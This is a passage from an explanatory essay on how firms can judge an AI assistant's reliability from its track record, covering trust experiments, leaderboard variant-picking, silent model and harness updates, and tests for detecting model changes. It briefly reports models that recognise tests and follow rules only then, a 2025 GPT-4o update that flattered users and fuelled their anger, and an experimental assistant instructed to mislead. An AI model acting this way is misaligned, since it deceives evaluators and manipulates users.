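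Before that screen, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. The stated accuracy still had an effect afterwards, but it explained just over 1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. In a second experiment with 757 people, some saw the model get only 55% right. Whether they had been told 60% or 90% then made no detectable difference. In a third, with 1,042 people, the observed score affected how far people followed the model whatever accuracy they had been told.

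These results suggest that people will give up a seller's claim when their own experience contradicts it, perhaps too readily. A model that gets 16 of 20 predictions right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%, so a score of 80% was poor evidence against a claim of either 60% or 90%. Yin and colleagues warn that a few observed cases can be a bad guide, and that people may wrongly reject an accurate model after an unlucky start.

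People also seemed to trust the model more if it had scored higher than they had. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest having people attempt a task before they use the model. This probably works only if they see both scores. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people judge which university students were likely to drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, but nobody learned which answers were correct. Those who answered first accepted no fewer of the wrong suggestions, and if anything accepted more.

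#### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

The strongest evidence that feedback matters comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. The fifth question tested how far participants still followed it.

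In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students weren't. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and some got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. This experiment left out the half-right assistant. In the fourth, 386 adults recruited online all got feedback. It compared AI advisers with human ones, using only advisers that were always right or half right.

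The third experiment is the clearest because its test was the hardest for the assistant. Each student's fifth question was one they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students came to agree with the assistant.

| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
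| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they followed the assistant that had been right far more often than the one that had been wrong. An assistant's record made no reliable difference without feedback, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

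The assistant influenced students more when they were less sure of their own answers. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, students had little confidence on the fifth question, and about nine in ten adopted the assistant's answer, whether it had been right, half right or wrong before. In the first experiment, even students who had just learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row followed it 61% of the time.

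The figure of 67% is less reassuring than it may look, because those students had learned from the assistant's record, and as a result two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Four right answers are a very short record, since random guessing would produce them one time in sixteen. But the students' confidence was not a reliable guide either. Across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. Deferring to an assistant with a perfect record was fairly sensible, and it failed because the experimenters had arranged for it to.

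An invoice assistant that prints a total without arguing for it is more like the one-line hint than the conversation. Hints persuaded far fewer people than the conversation did, and feedback helped with hints too. Without feedback, a hint that only named the wrong answer persuaded between 16% and 19% of students who had been confidently right. This is a good reason for staff to work out the correct totals before they see the assistant's figures.

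In the second experiment, students correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the others, but they relied on it no more than on the others. Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they followed it. A manager who surveys staff about the assistant may therefore learn little about how many totals they accept unread.

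Students also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but the students couldn't have proved that from its wrong answers alone.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not pay participants for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations in one sitting. The first three experiments used students at a single American university. The assistants also argued for answers that the researchers had assigned, whereas ordinary errors are accidental and may be easier or harder to spot. An accountant who has used the same product for a year and is responsible for the accounts might learn much more from experience.

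Still, many offices resemble the groups without feedback. A clerk who accepts invoice totals all day and never hears which ones were wrong has no record to learn from. The firm can fix this cheaply by telling staff the results of each month's checks, including the error rate for each type of invoice. It shouldn't expect them to revise their estimates of the model's reliability in their heads. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people combine AI recommendations with their own beliefs, and concludes that people may not treat advice from an opaque algorithm as a signal of known strength.

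### Public benchmarks as a substitute

Testing takes time, and developers publish many test scores that are useful for drawing up a shortlist. A benchmark with thousands of questions also gives a more precise score than a test on 200 invoices. But the benchmark may measure a different task, it may have been run with a different host, harness or settings from the customer's, and sometimes the tested model isn't the one on sale.

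In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. To support its claim of a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A careful reader could have noticed that Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but the announcement did not describe how that version differed from the downloadable one.

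LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised entry's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

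A company choosing a model from the leaderboard would have ended up with a different model from the one ranked, even though the developer and product name matched. Even if the entry had been honest, an accounting firm would have learned little from it, because voters reward answers they like, while the firm needs correct invoice totals.

#### Choosing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The paper argues that a few companies gained an unfair advantage by testing many variants and disclosing only the scores they liked. This inflates scores even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance typically moves each score by about ten points in either direction. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

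LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, that larger companies submitted more because they built more, and that the site had published this policy in March 2024. This answers the charge of secrecy better than it answers the statistical objection, since the best of 27 scores is biased upwards even if everyone knows the rules.

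The site, now called Arena, has since dealt with part of the problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Developers may still test several variants in private, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* treats a model's score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Fresh votes correct for the chance that the chosen variant scored highest by luck, but developers can still train a model to please voters.

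The accounting firm can make the same mistake with its own tests. If it tries five assistants on 200 invoices each and buys the one with the fewest errors, luck probably lowered that assistant's error count a little. The firm should test the chosen assistant again on new invoices and use the second result as its estimate.

#### Models that recognise a test

AI companies and independent evaluators have found that recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that some then behave differently, for instance by breaking fewer rules. This weakens benchmarks of conduct, such as how often an agent cheats or exceeds its permissions, more than benchmarks of skill. A model that can read a smudged figure in a test can probably do so at work, but it may follow the rules in a test because it has recognized the test.

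An advantage of checking real invoices is that nothing marks them as a test. They come from real suppliers and reach the assistant through the usual upload page, and the firm checks the assistant's work afterwards. A firm that lets an agent do more, such as make payments, can likewise review a random sample of what the agent did on ordinary days.

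## What silent updates do to a track record

The accounting firm's 200 checked invoices help predict next month's errors only if the same system, or a system that makes mostly the same mistakes, is still running then.

The rule for adding new results to old ones assumes that the error rate stays the same. Suppose the firm has reached Beta(5,220), an expected error rate of 2.2%, when an update it hasn't heard about raises the true rate to 10%. If it keeps checking 50 invoices a month, it finds about 5 errors in the first month, and adding these results to the old ones gives Beta(10,265), or 3.6%. Its estimate would take 650 checks, or 13 months, to reach 8%, and a firm with a longer record would need even more.

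If the firm knew about the update, it could treat the old version as another of the developer's earlier models. Reputation was worth 25 observations in this example, so the firm might reduce the old record to 25 observations with the same average error rate. The same 5 errors in 50 checks would then raise the estimate to 7.4%. The firm would have to judge how much to cut, since fixing a typo in the instructions matters less than switching to a new model. But a firm that doesn't know about an update has no reason to cut anything. If the update made the assistant better, the firm will waste time on checks it no longer needs.

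AI companies have published fairly detailed accounts of several such changes, each at a different layer between the developer and the user.

### New weights: ChatGPT in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly trained version, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

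Before the launch, a few of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new OpenAI model said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The tests it did run had good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI relied on those results and launched the model despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

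Users knew much less. OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that it explained too little in its release notes about what had changed. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name.

OpenAI published two explanations of its April update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer one that followed on 2 May. The second explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during reinforcement learning, and that the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so this signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI's early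 assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

This incident is a problem for anyone whose track record is based on user satisfaction. The people in OpenAI's trial liked the new version, so a record of their ratings would have improved as the model got worse. A record of invoice totals checked for accuracy would be safer, although it might have missed the problem too. A sycophantic model can probably still read a printed figure, but it might do worse when a clerk types "this comes to 1,700, doesn't it?" about an invoice for 1,200. The firm would find that out only if it had tested such questions.

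### Hosting faults: Claude in August and September 2025

A model's answers can get worse even if its weights don't change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the computers and software that served its Claude models in late summer 2025.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, and these servers gave worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load among its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted.

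Suppose the invoice assistant ran on Sonnet 4 and misread 2% of totals on the right servers and 12% on the wrong ones (both rates are invented). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would have been 2.08%, too close to 2% for anyone checking 200 invoices to notice the difference. In the worst hour it would have been 3.6%. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. A firm that uploaded a whole batch in one conversation might have had an error rate of 12%, while another firm had 2%. Each could have reported its experience accurately and still concluded that the other was mistaken.

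The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, an error that is at least easy to see.

The third fault was much harder to find. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's servers used a shortcut to find these, and on one type of chip the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, leaving out the most likely token. In an invoice total, the missing token might be the correct digit. A workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally hiding the fault. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

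This fault depended on conditions unrelated to the question, such as how many requests the server was processing together and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. A user who saw a strange answer, tried again and got a good one would naturally have attributed the first to chance.

#### What Anthropic knew

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic says it couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't see the answers users had complained about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with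 that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own services on 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. Between 2 and 12 September, it rolled back the changes that had caused the other two faults.

#### Better service from an intermediary

A developer doesn't always run its own model best. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the share affected in Anthropic's worst hour. On Google's cloud, it affected fewer than one request in 200,000. The other two faults didn't affect the outside platforms.

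This means that hosts can give different results even when the developer has "strict equivalence standards" for all of them, as Anthropic says it has. The incident doesn't show that Amazon is generally the better host, because Anthropic's own service happened to receive the changes that went wrong, and Amazon's customers were still waiting for the correction when Anthropic published its account. Pinning a version wouldn't have helped, since the weights stayed the same throughout.

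### Harness changes: Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What went wrong | What Anthropic says it told users at the time |
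|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Answers were less intelligent | It explained the reason in a message inside the product |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model forgot why it had done things | Nothing mentioned |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation later showed a 3% drop | Nothing mentioned |

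A person who used Opus 4.6 throughout and kept a careful log would have had trouble interpreting it. At least one of the three changes was in effect on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. Because the changes overlapped, the log would have covered seven periods and five different combinations of changes between February and late April, even if nothing else in the harness had changed. The model's name and weights stayed the same throughout.

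Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting because the model sometimes spent so long reasoning at the old one that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster for most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and later added notices at startup and a more visible control, but most users didn't change the setting. Telling users about a change therefore doesn't ensure that they act on it. Some may have preferred the speed, although enough users complained that Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

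Users had less chance with the second change. Anthropic meant it to make resuming an old session cheaper, but it introduced a bug that got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Users could see only that the model seemed forgetful and repetitive and, in some cases, that they were reaching their usage limits faster than before.

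Many of Anthropic's own staff used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features, so their experience was not a track record for the version customers had. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the public version. The instruction to write less had also shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

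If the seller of an invoice assistant tells the model to keep its answers short to save money, the assistant might stop mentioning that an invoice shows two different totals. The figures it does give could still be as accurate as before.

### Retired names: DeepSeek in September 2026

Developers sometimes retire a model but keep its name working by sending requests to a newer one. For example, in its launch notice for V4.1 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than V4 Pro, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1 Flash, at the lower price, until it released V4.1 Pro.

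DeepSeek also emailed customers to say that the new model had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics" (reposted by lionkor, 2026, in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*). It invited them to report problems from their own comparisons, which they had about four days to make.

Some customers objected. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports one developer saying that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro might not want to start testing V4.1 Flash in production. Another, who ran educational software, said that each new model followed safety instructions slightly differently and so required a new content review.

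IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced the rerouting on 9 September, postponed it on the 10th and cancelled it on the 11th, before it took effect. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) says that the company kept V4 Pro available "in response to user demand", and it records no later change to that decision up to mid-November. But in November DeepSeek's launch notice still described the rerouting, so a customer who read only that page would have thought that V4 Pro was gone.

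#### One name and several models

DeepSeek did reroute two other names on 10 September, "deepseek-v4-flash" and the name of an experimental version of that model that could read images. It had also been replacing the weights behind its names for months. The table shows which model answered customers who never changed the model name in their software.

| From | Model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" |
|---|---|
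| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash, preview version |
| 31 July | V4 Flash, official version, with the same architecture and new training |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash, with a new architecture |
| 17 October | An updated V4.1 Flash, presumably, since DeepSeek replaced the model that the old name pointed to |

According to the log's entries, the older name "deepseek-chat" pointed to eleven successive models between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every two months. A customer's two years of good results from "deepseek-chat" were therefore more a track record of DeepSeek as a company than of any one of its models.

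An update that a developer announces to its customers can still be silent for their customers. DeepSeek logged each of these changes, but the people who read the log usually work for the company that sells the wrapper. If the invoice assistant ran on "deepseek-v4-flash", the seller could have read about each change the day it happened, while the accounting firm saw the same upload page from April to October.

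#### Whether the new model was better at everything

DeepSeek had grounds for its claim about V4.1 Flash. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, the new model scored 90.6 and V4 Pro scored 87.9. It also led on most of the other tests with both scores in the log. But on HLE, a difficult exam across many academic subjects, it scored 36.8 without tools, compared with 42.7 for V4 Pro. Even on the exam's text-only questions, it scored only 39.1. With tools such as web search, V4.1 Flash led by 63.9 to 60.0.

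Customers who used the model for programming would probably have gained from the switch, while those who asked it hard factual questions without search might have lost, but both groups would have received the same email.

### Whether users notice

Users spotted two of these problems before the companies had explained them, but the best evidence about individuals gives less reason to rely on noticing. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, recruited 252 people online to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model gave them a ranked list of similar faces, and they decided which, if any, showed the same person. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the software chose at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021, without showing which.

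On these photographs, the newer model scored 0.79 for how high it ranked the correct matches, and the older one scored 0.41. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches, and the older one found 54%. The newer model also returned fewer faces per search, about 20 compared with about 378.

After every search except the first, participants said how similar the model seemed to the previous one, which gave 1,764 judgements. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They correctly identified 56.98% of the cases where the model had changed, but only 38.38% of those where it hadn't.

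People therefore reported a change 61.62% of the time when there had been none, slightly more often than when there had been one. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as people being better at noticing changes than sameness, but participants may have leaned towards answering "different" whatever happened. On these figures, a person's report that the model had changed was no evidence that it had.

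People judged whether the model had changed by their own impression of its accuracy. The more their accuracy ratings for two searches differed, the more likely they were to say that it had changed. The number of results and the speed had no detectable effect on their judgements, although the screen showed both for the two searches side by side. Impressions of accuracy depend heavily on the task. Almost every search used a new portrait, and an unusual face with no match in the database could make a good model look bad. One participant thought a model had started to consider ethnic features and took this as a sign of a new system, but the model had not changed.

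Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate on average, but they couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from a new model or a new photograph. They were also new to the task and made only eight searches each, whereas a clerk who has processed invoices with the same assistant for a year has a much better idea of what is normal. On the other hand, participants were asked after every search whether the model had changed, and the clerk gets no such prompt.

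These results help to explain why Anthropic took so long to react in 2025. If people often sense a change that hasn't happened, a company with millions of users will receive complaints about declining quality every week, even when nothing is wrong. The first complaints about a real fault then look like all the others. OpenAI saw its problem within three days, probably because the new version had reached everyone and the flattery was easy to recognise. A rise in misread totals from 2% to 3.6% is less obvious, and the firm would need statistical tests on a fixed set of invoices to detect it.

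### How a better model can lead to worse books

A model's old track record can be too optimistic even if an update has improved the model. Mohanty and colleagues cite earlier research which found that updating a model doesn't always improve how well people perform with it. One reason is that people learn where a model fails and direct their checks there, and an update that reduces the number of errors can also move some of them to places people don't check.

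The accounting firm earlier found error rates of 12% for photographed invoices and 1% for typed ones. Suppose it therefore checks all 200 photographed invoices each month and accepts the 1,800 typed ones unchecked. An update then makes the assistant much better at photographed invoices, but the assistant starts to overlook deposits customers have already paid, which appear on 100 of the typed invoices. The figures are invented.

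| | Errors a month before the update | Errors a month after it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 photographed invoices | 24 | 4 |
| 100 typed invoices with a deposit | 1 | 12 |
| 1,700 other typed invoices | 17 | 17 |
| All invoices | 42 | 33 |
| Errors that reach the books if staff check only the photographs | 18 | 29 |

The assistant now makes about a fifth fewer errors, and the seller can truthfully advertise the improvement. But the number of wrong totals in the books has risen by more than half, because staff are still guarding against the old model's weakness. If they knew where the errors now occur, they could check the 100 invoices with deposits instead of the 200 photographs. That would halve their work and let 21 errors through. Checking both groups would let 17 through, slightly fewer than before the update.

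The firm's detailed record made it more vulnerable to the update. If it had checked a random tenth of all invoices instead, it would have let through about 38 errors before the update and 30 after, so it would have benefited from the better model. Targeted checks still let through fewer errors than that in both months, so targeting remains worthwhile. But a detailed record can go out of date in more ways than a simple one, so a firm that relies on it has more reason to keep sampling the invoices it thinks are safe.

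### Telling people what changed

Being told only that an update had taken place wouldn't help the firm find the invoices with deposits. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested what kind of information helps people judge an update. They analysed results from 280 people, who each trained a simple software agent to move around a grid and collect some coloured balls while avoiding lava and other balls. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves, and the software then offered a new version that fitted their corrections.

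Some of these updates made the agent worse. Participants who got every update automatically received just a text notice, and only 65% of their updates improved the agent's average score across 18 grids. The other participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One group saw them on the grid they had just used for the corrections, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

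The choice of grid mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the grid with the largest difference chose the better version 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar grid did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told everyone that an update could make the agent worse. The familiar grid was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that grid, but people could infer little from this about the other grids.

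People couldn't tell which demonstration helped them more. The groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and those who saw the familiar grid gave the highest ratings for understanding how their feedback had changed the agent. A seller that surveyed customers about its release notes might therefore choose a less useful format.

Solomon and colleagues used a toy world with ready-made agents, and their participants had trained the agent themselves, which may have made them more willing to believe it had improved. An accountant who never asked for an update might be more suspicious. But the idea carries over fairly easily. A seller could run the old and new versions of its assistant on the same few thousand invoices and show customers those where the totals differ most. In the example above, many of these invoices would include deposits, and a clerk could see the pattern within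 a minute.

The seller is much better placed than the firm to list the largest differences between the old and new versions, because it can usually run both, whereas the firm often loses access to the old one when the new one arrives. But the seller also has a reason not to publish that list, because it would include the cases that got worse, and a marketing department would rather publish the average.

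### How to read the incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing explanations, and one can read these as evidence that the institutions work. OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled its own testers. Anthropic gave the share of requests it had misrouted, which no outsider could have calculated, and admitted that its customers had noticed a decline its evaluations had missed. Both withdrew the changes, and in 2026 Anthropic also reset its subscribers' usage limits as compensation. DeepSeek cancelled an unpopular plan within two days. A company that cared only about appearances could have made the repairs quietly and left its users doubting their own judgement.

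The same reports can be read less favorably. Anthropic said it had a high bar for infrastructure changes, but its customers still had six weeks of intermittent faults. It promised better evaluations in 2025, but in 2026 it made a series of harmful changes starting on 4 March and did not undo all of them until 20 April. In both cases, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates came only after an unannounced one had gone wrong.

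Anthropic can partly explain why problems recurred. Its 2025 promises concerned the servers, and in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers were fine. The new faults were in the harness, where it has since tightened its controls too. This suggests that the company learns from its failures, but that fixing one layer does little to prevent faults in another.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two readings goes away once we look at what the companies had assured people of. Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand and never intentionally degrades its models. Those statements are about its motives, and they may have been true throughout both incidents. They didn't support the conclusion of a user who took them as statements about performance and assumed that the answers in late August 2025 were as good as those in July. The reports are good evidence that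 these companies will admit and fix a serious fault, but poor evidence about how many totals an assistant is misreading this week.

The reports contain dates, which have a practical use that neither reading mentions. According to Anthropic's account, the fault that inserted stray characters affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September 2025. A firm that processes 2,000 invoices a month would have handled about 600 in those nine days. If it had recorded when the assistant read each one, it could have checked those 600 instead of the whole year's. But it would also have had to know that its assistant ran on Sonnet 4 and that the seller bought access directly from Anthropic, because the fault didn't affect customers who went through Amazon or Google.

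## Measuring whether the model has changed

The accounting firm would have less need to check for updates if the model behind its assistant stayed the same. Hosts sell something close to this in pinned versions, which they promise not to replace under the same name. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers to expect different behaviour from one version to the next, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own tests. If the firm buys a wrapper, only the wrapper's seller can pin the model.

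### How long a pin lasts

Anthropic says many people assume that a model name without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", always leads to the newest version, when it refers to a fixed copy. That assumption was correct for the previous generation, when "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the most recent dated copy.

Pinned models are also retired eventually. *Model deprecations* commits Anthropic to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. The September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on 30 November 2026, two months after Anthropic told customers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It makes an exception for safety and compliance problems. In October 2026 it gave users of the pinned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models three months' notice. So a firm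 can probably build a record on one pinned model for about a year before it has to start again.

Requests for a retired Claude model fail, and according to Google's *model versions*, requests for Google's retired models typically do too. This is inconvenient, but it stops customers from unknowingly applying an old model's record to a new one. Amazon sets its own retirement schedule for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, and Anthropic tells cloud platform users to look up their dates instead of waiting for an email.

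Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it for comparison. Access can narrow earlier. Since September 2026 Google has offered its Gemini 2.5 models only to customers who had actively used them before, so a newly hired auditor might be unable to test them. The firm should therefore save the assistant's answers while the old version is still running.

Doubt about whether a model has changed is greatest for preview models. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a customer on Google's developer forum describes sending batches of 33 short audio clips to a preview model, with settings unchanged since April. The results had become less consistent, and the customer asked whether Google had swapped the model under the same name. A swap, a fault or chance could have caused this, and the customer had no way to tell which.

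### What a pin leaves free to change

Hosts once made stronger promises about keeping a model unchanged. A forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 assurance that it would not make changes to a pinned model "that impact the outputs". Anthropic's current promise allows it to change the software that serves the model, and the company says such a change is the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave differently.

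OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed a fault in how they received images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A firm that had tested one of these models on invoices before the fix could have a record that understated the model's performance.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) measured how often the system behind a pinned name changes. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to some responses and says it identifies the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from one account with the same settings. The steadiest name, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared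 in only 18.8% of responses. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 codes.

These codes show that a pinned name can lead to many configurations, but not that anyone altered the weights, or even that the answers changed. Customers can't use the code to find out whether the difference matters. OpenAI has not published exactly what it means, and the code may change when a request goes to a different type of server. OpenAI has also deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface.

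### How to test for a change

The firm can look for changes itself by comparing the assistant's answers over time. It could do so as follows.

1. Choose 20 old invoices and write a fixed prompt for each, such as "Describe this invoice in two sentences." A description gives the test more to work with than a bare total.
2. Send each prompt ten times, because answers vary, and save all 200 with the date.
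3. A month later, send the same prompts another ten times each, with the same settings.
4. Measure how far the new answers differ from the old ones, for example in average length.
5. Mix the old and new answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups of ten, and measure the difference again. Repeat this a thousand times on a computer.
6. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce a difference as large as the real one.

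If the model has not changed, the real division into old and new is just another random division, so it will look this unusual only about 5% of the time. At this false-alarm rate, a firm that tests every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) gives a monthly threshold of about 0.4% and keeps the chance for the whole year below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect.

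An answer that differs from last month's doesn't show that the model has changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set two models with public weights to choose the most probable token every time, which should make their answers repeatable. They sent 100 prompts to their own copies and to several hosts, and the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software probably changed a word, after which the rest of the answer diverged.

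Customers have also lost some control over randomness. Testers used to get steadier answers by lowering the temperature, a setting that determines how often a model picks less probable words. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. Testers of these models have to collect more answers instead.

### What the tests can detect

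#### Length and tone

The test can use simple measurements. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts each. They measured features such as word count, the share of long words, and how positive the tone was. They compared two sets of texts at a time using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word count, this test calculates the share of texts in each set that are shorter than each possible length, then finds the largest gap between the two shares.

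Word count worked about as well as much more elaborate measures. Dima and colleagues also mixed texts from two of the models to see how small a change they could detect. With 11,000 texts in each set, they could use word count to detect a difference of three percentage points in the mix 97% of the time, but never a difference of two. Few firms would collect that many texts. The models were also quite unlike each other and old (OpenAI had retired four of the five by January 2024), so an update to a modern model could be harder to detect.

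The method can also detect a change in the harness. Dima and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for 3,000 book reviews. They then added a line to its instructions telling it to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and asked for 3,000 more. The new reviews looked normal individually, but their average tone score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A similar line about the brightest and happiest LLM also lowered the average, to 0.48. The weights were the same throughout, so a firm that detected such a shift would have to ask the seller what had changed.

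#### Lower precision and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested whether several methods could detect a host changing a model to save money. They trained programs to tell the model's texts from those of a copy stored at lower precision, but the programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

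Another test checks, token by token, whether two answers from different sources agree less often than two from the same source. It had some success when a large model's host used a lower-precision copy for every request. When only 20% of the answers came from that copy, the test reported a change about 5% of the time, which was its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it usually failed even when every answer came from the copy.

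A substitution that is hard to detect may do little harm, but users can't assume so. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge at full precision and 77.8% at lower precision, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test.

A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using one public set of prompts and one private set. If the private set shows a change but the public one doesn't, the host may have adapted to the public prompts. The firm's own invoices would work well as private prompts because they look like its other requests.

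#### Answers the named model would be unlikely to write

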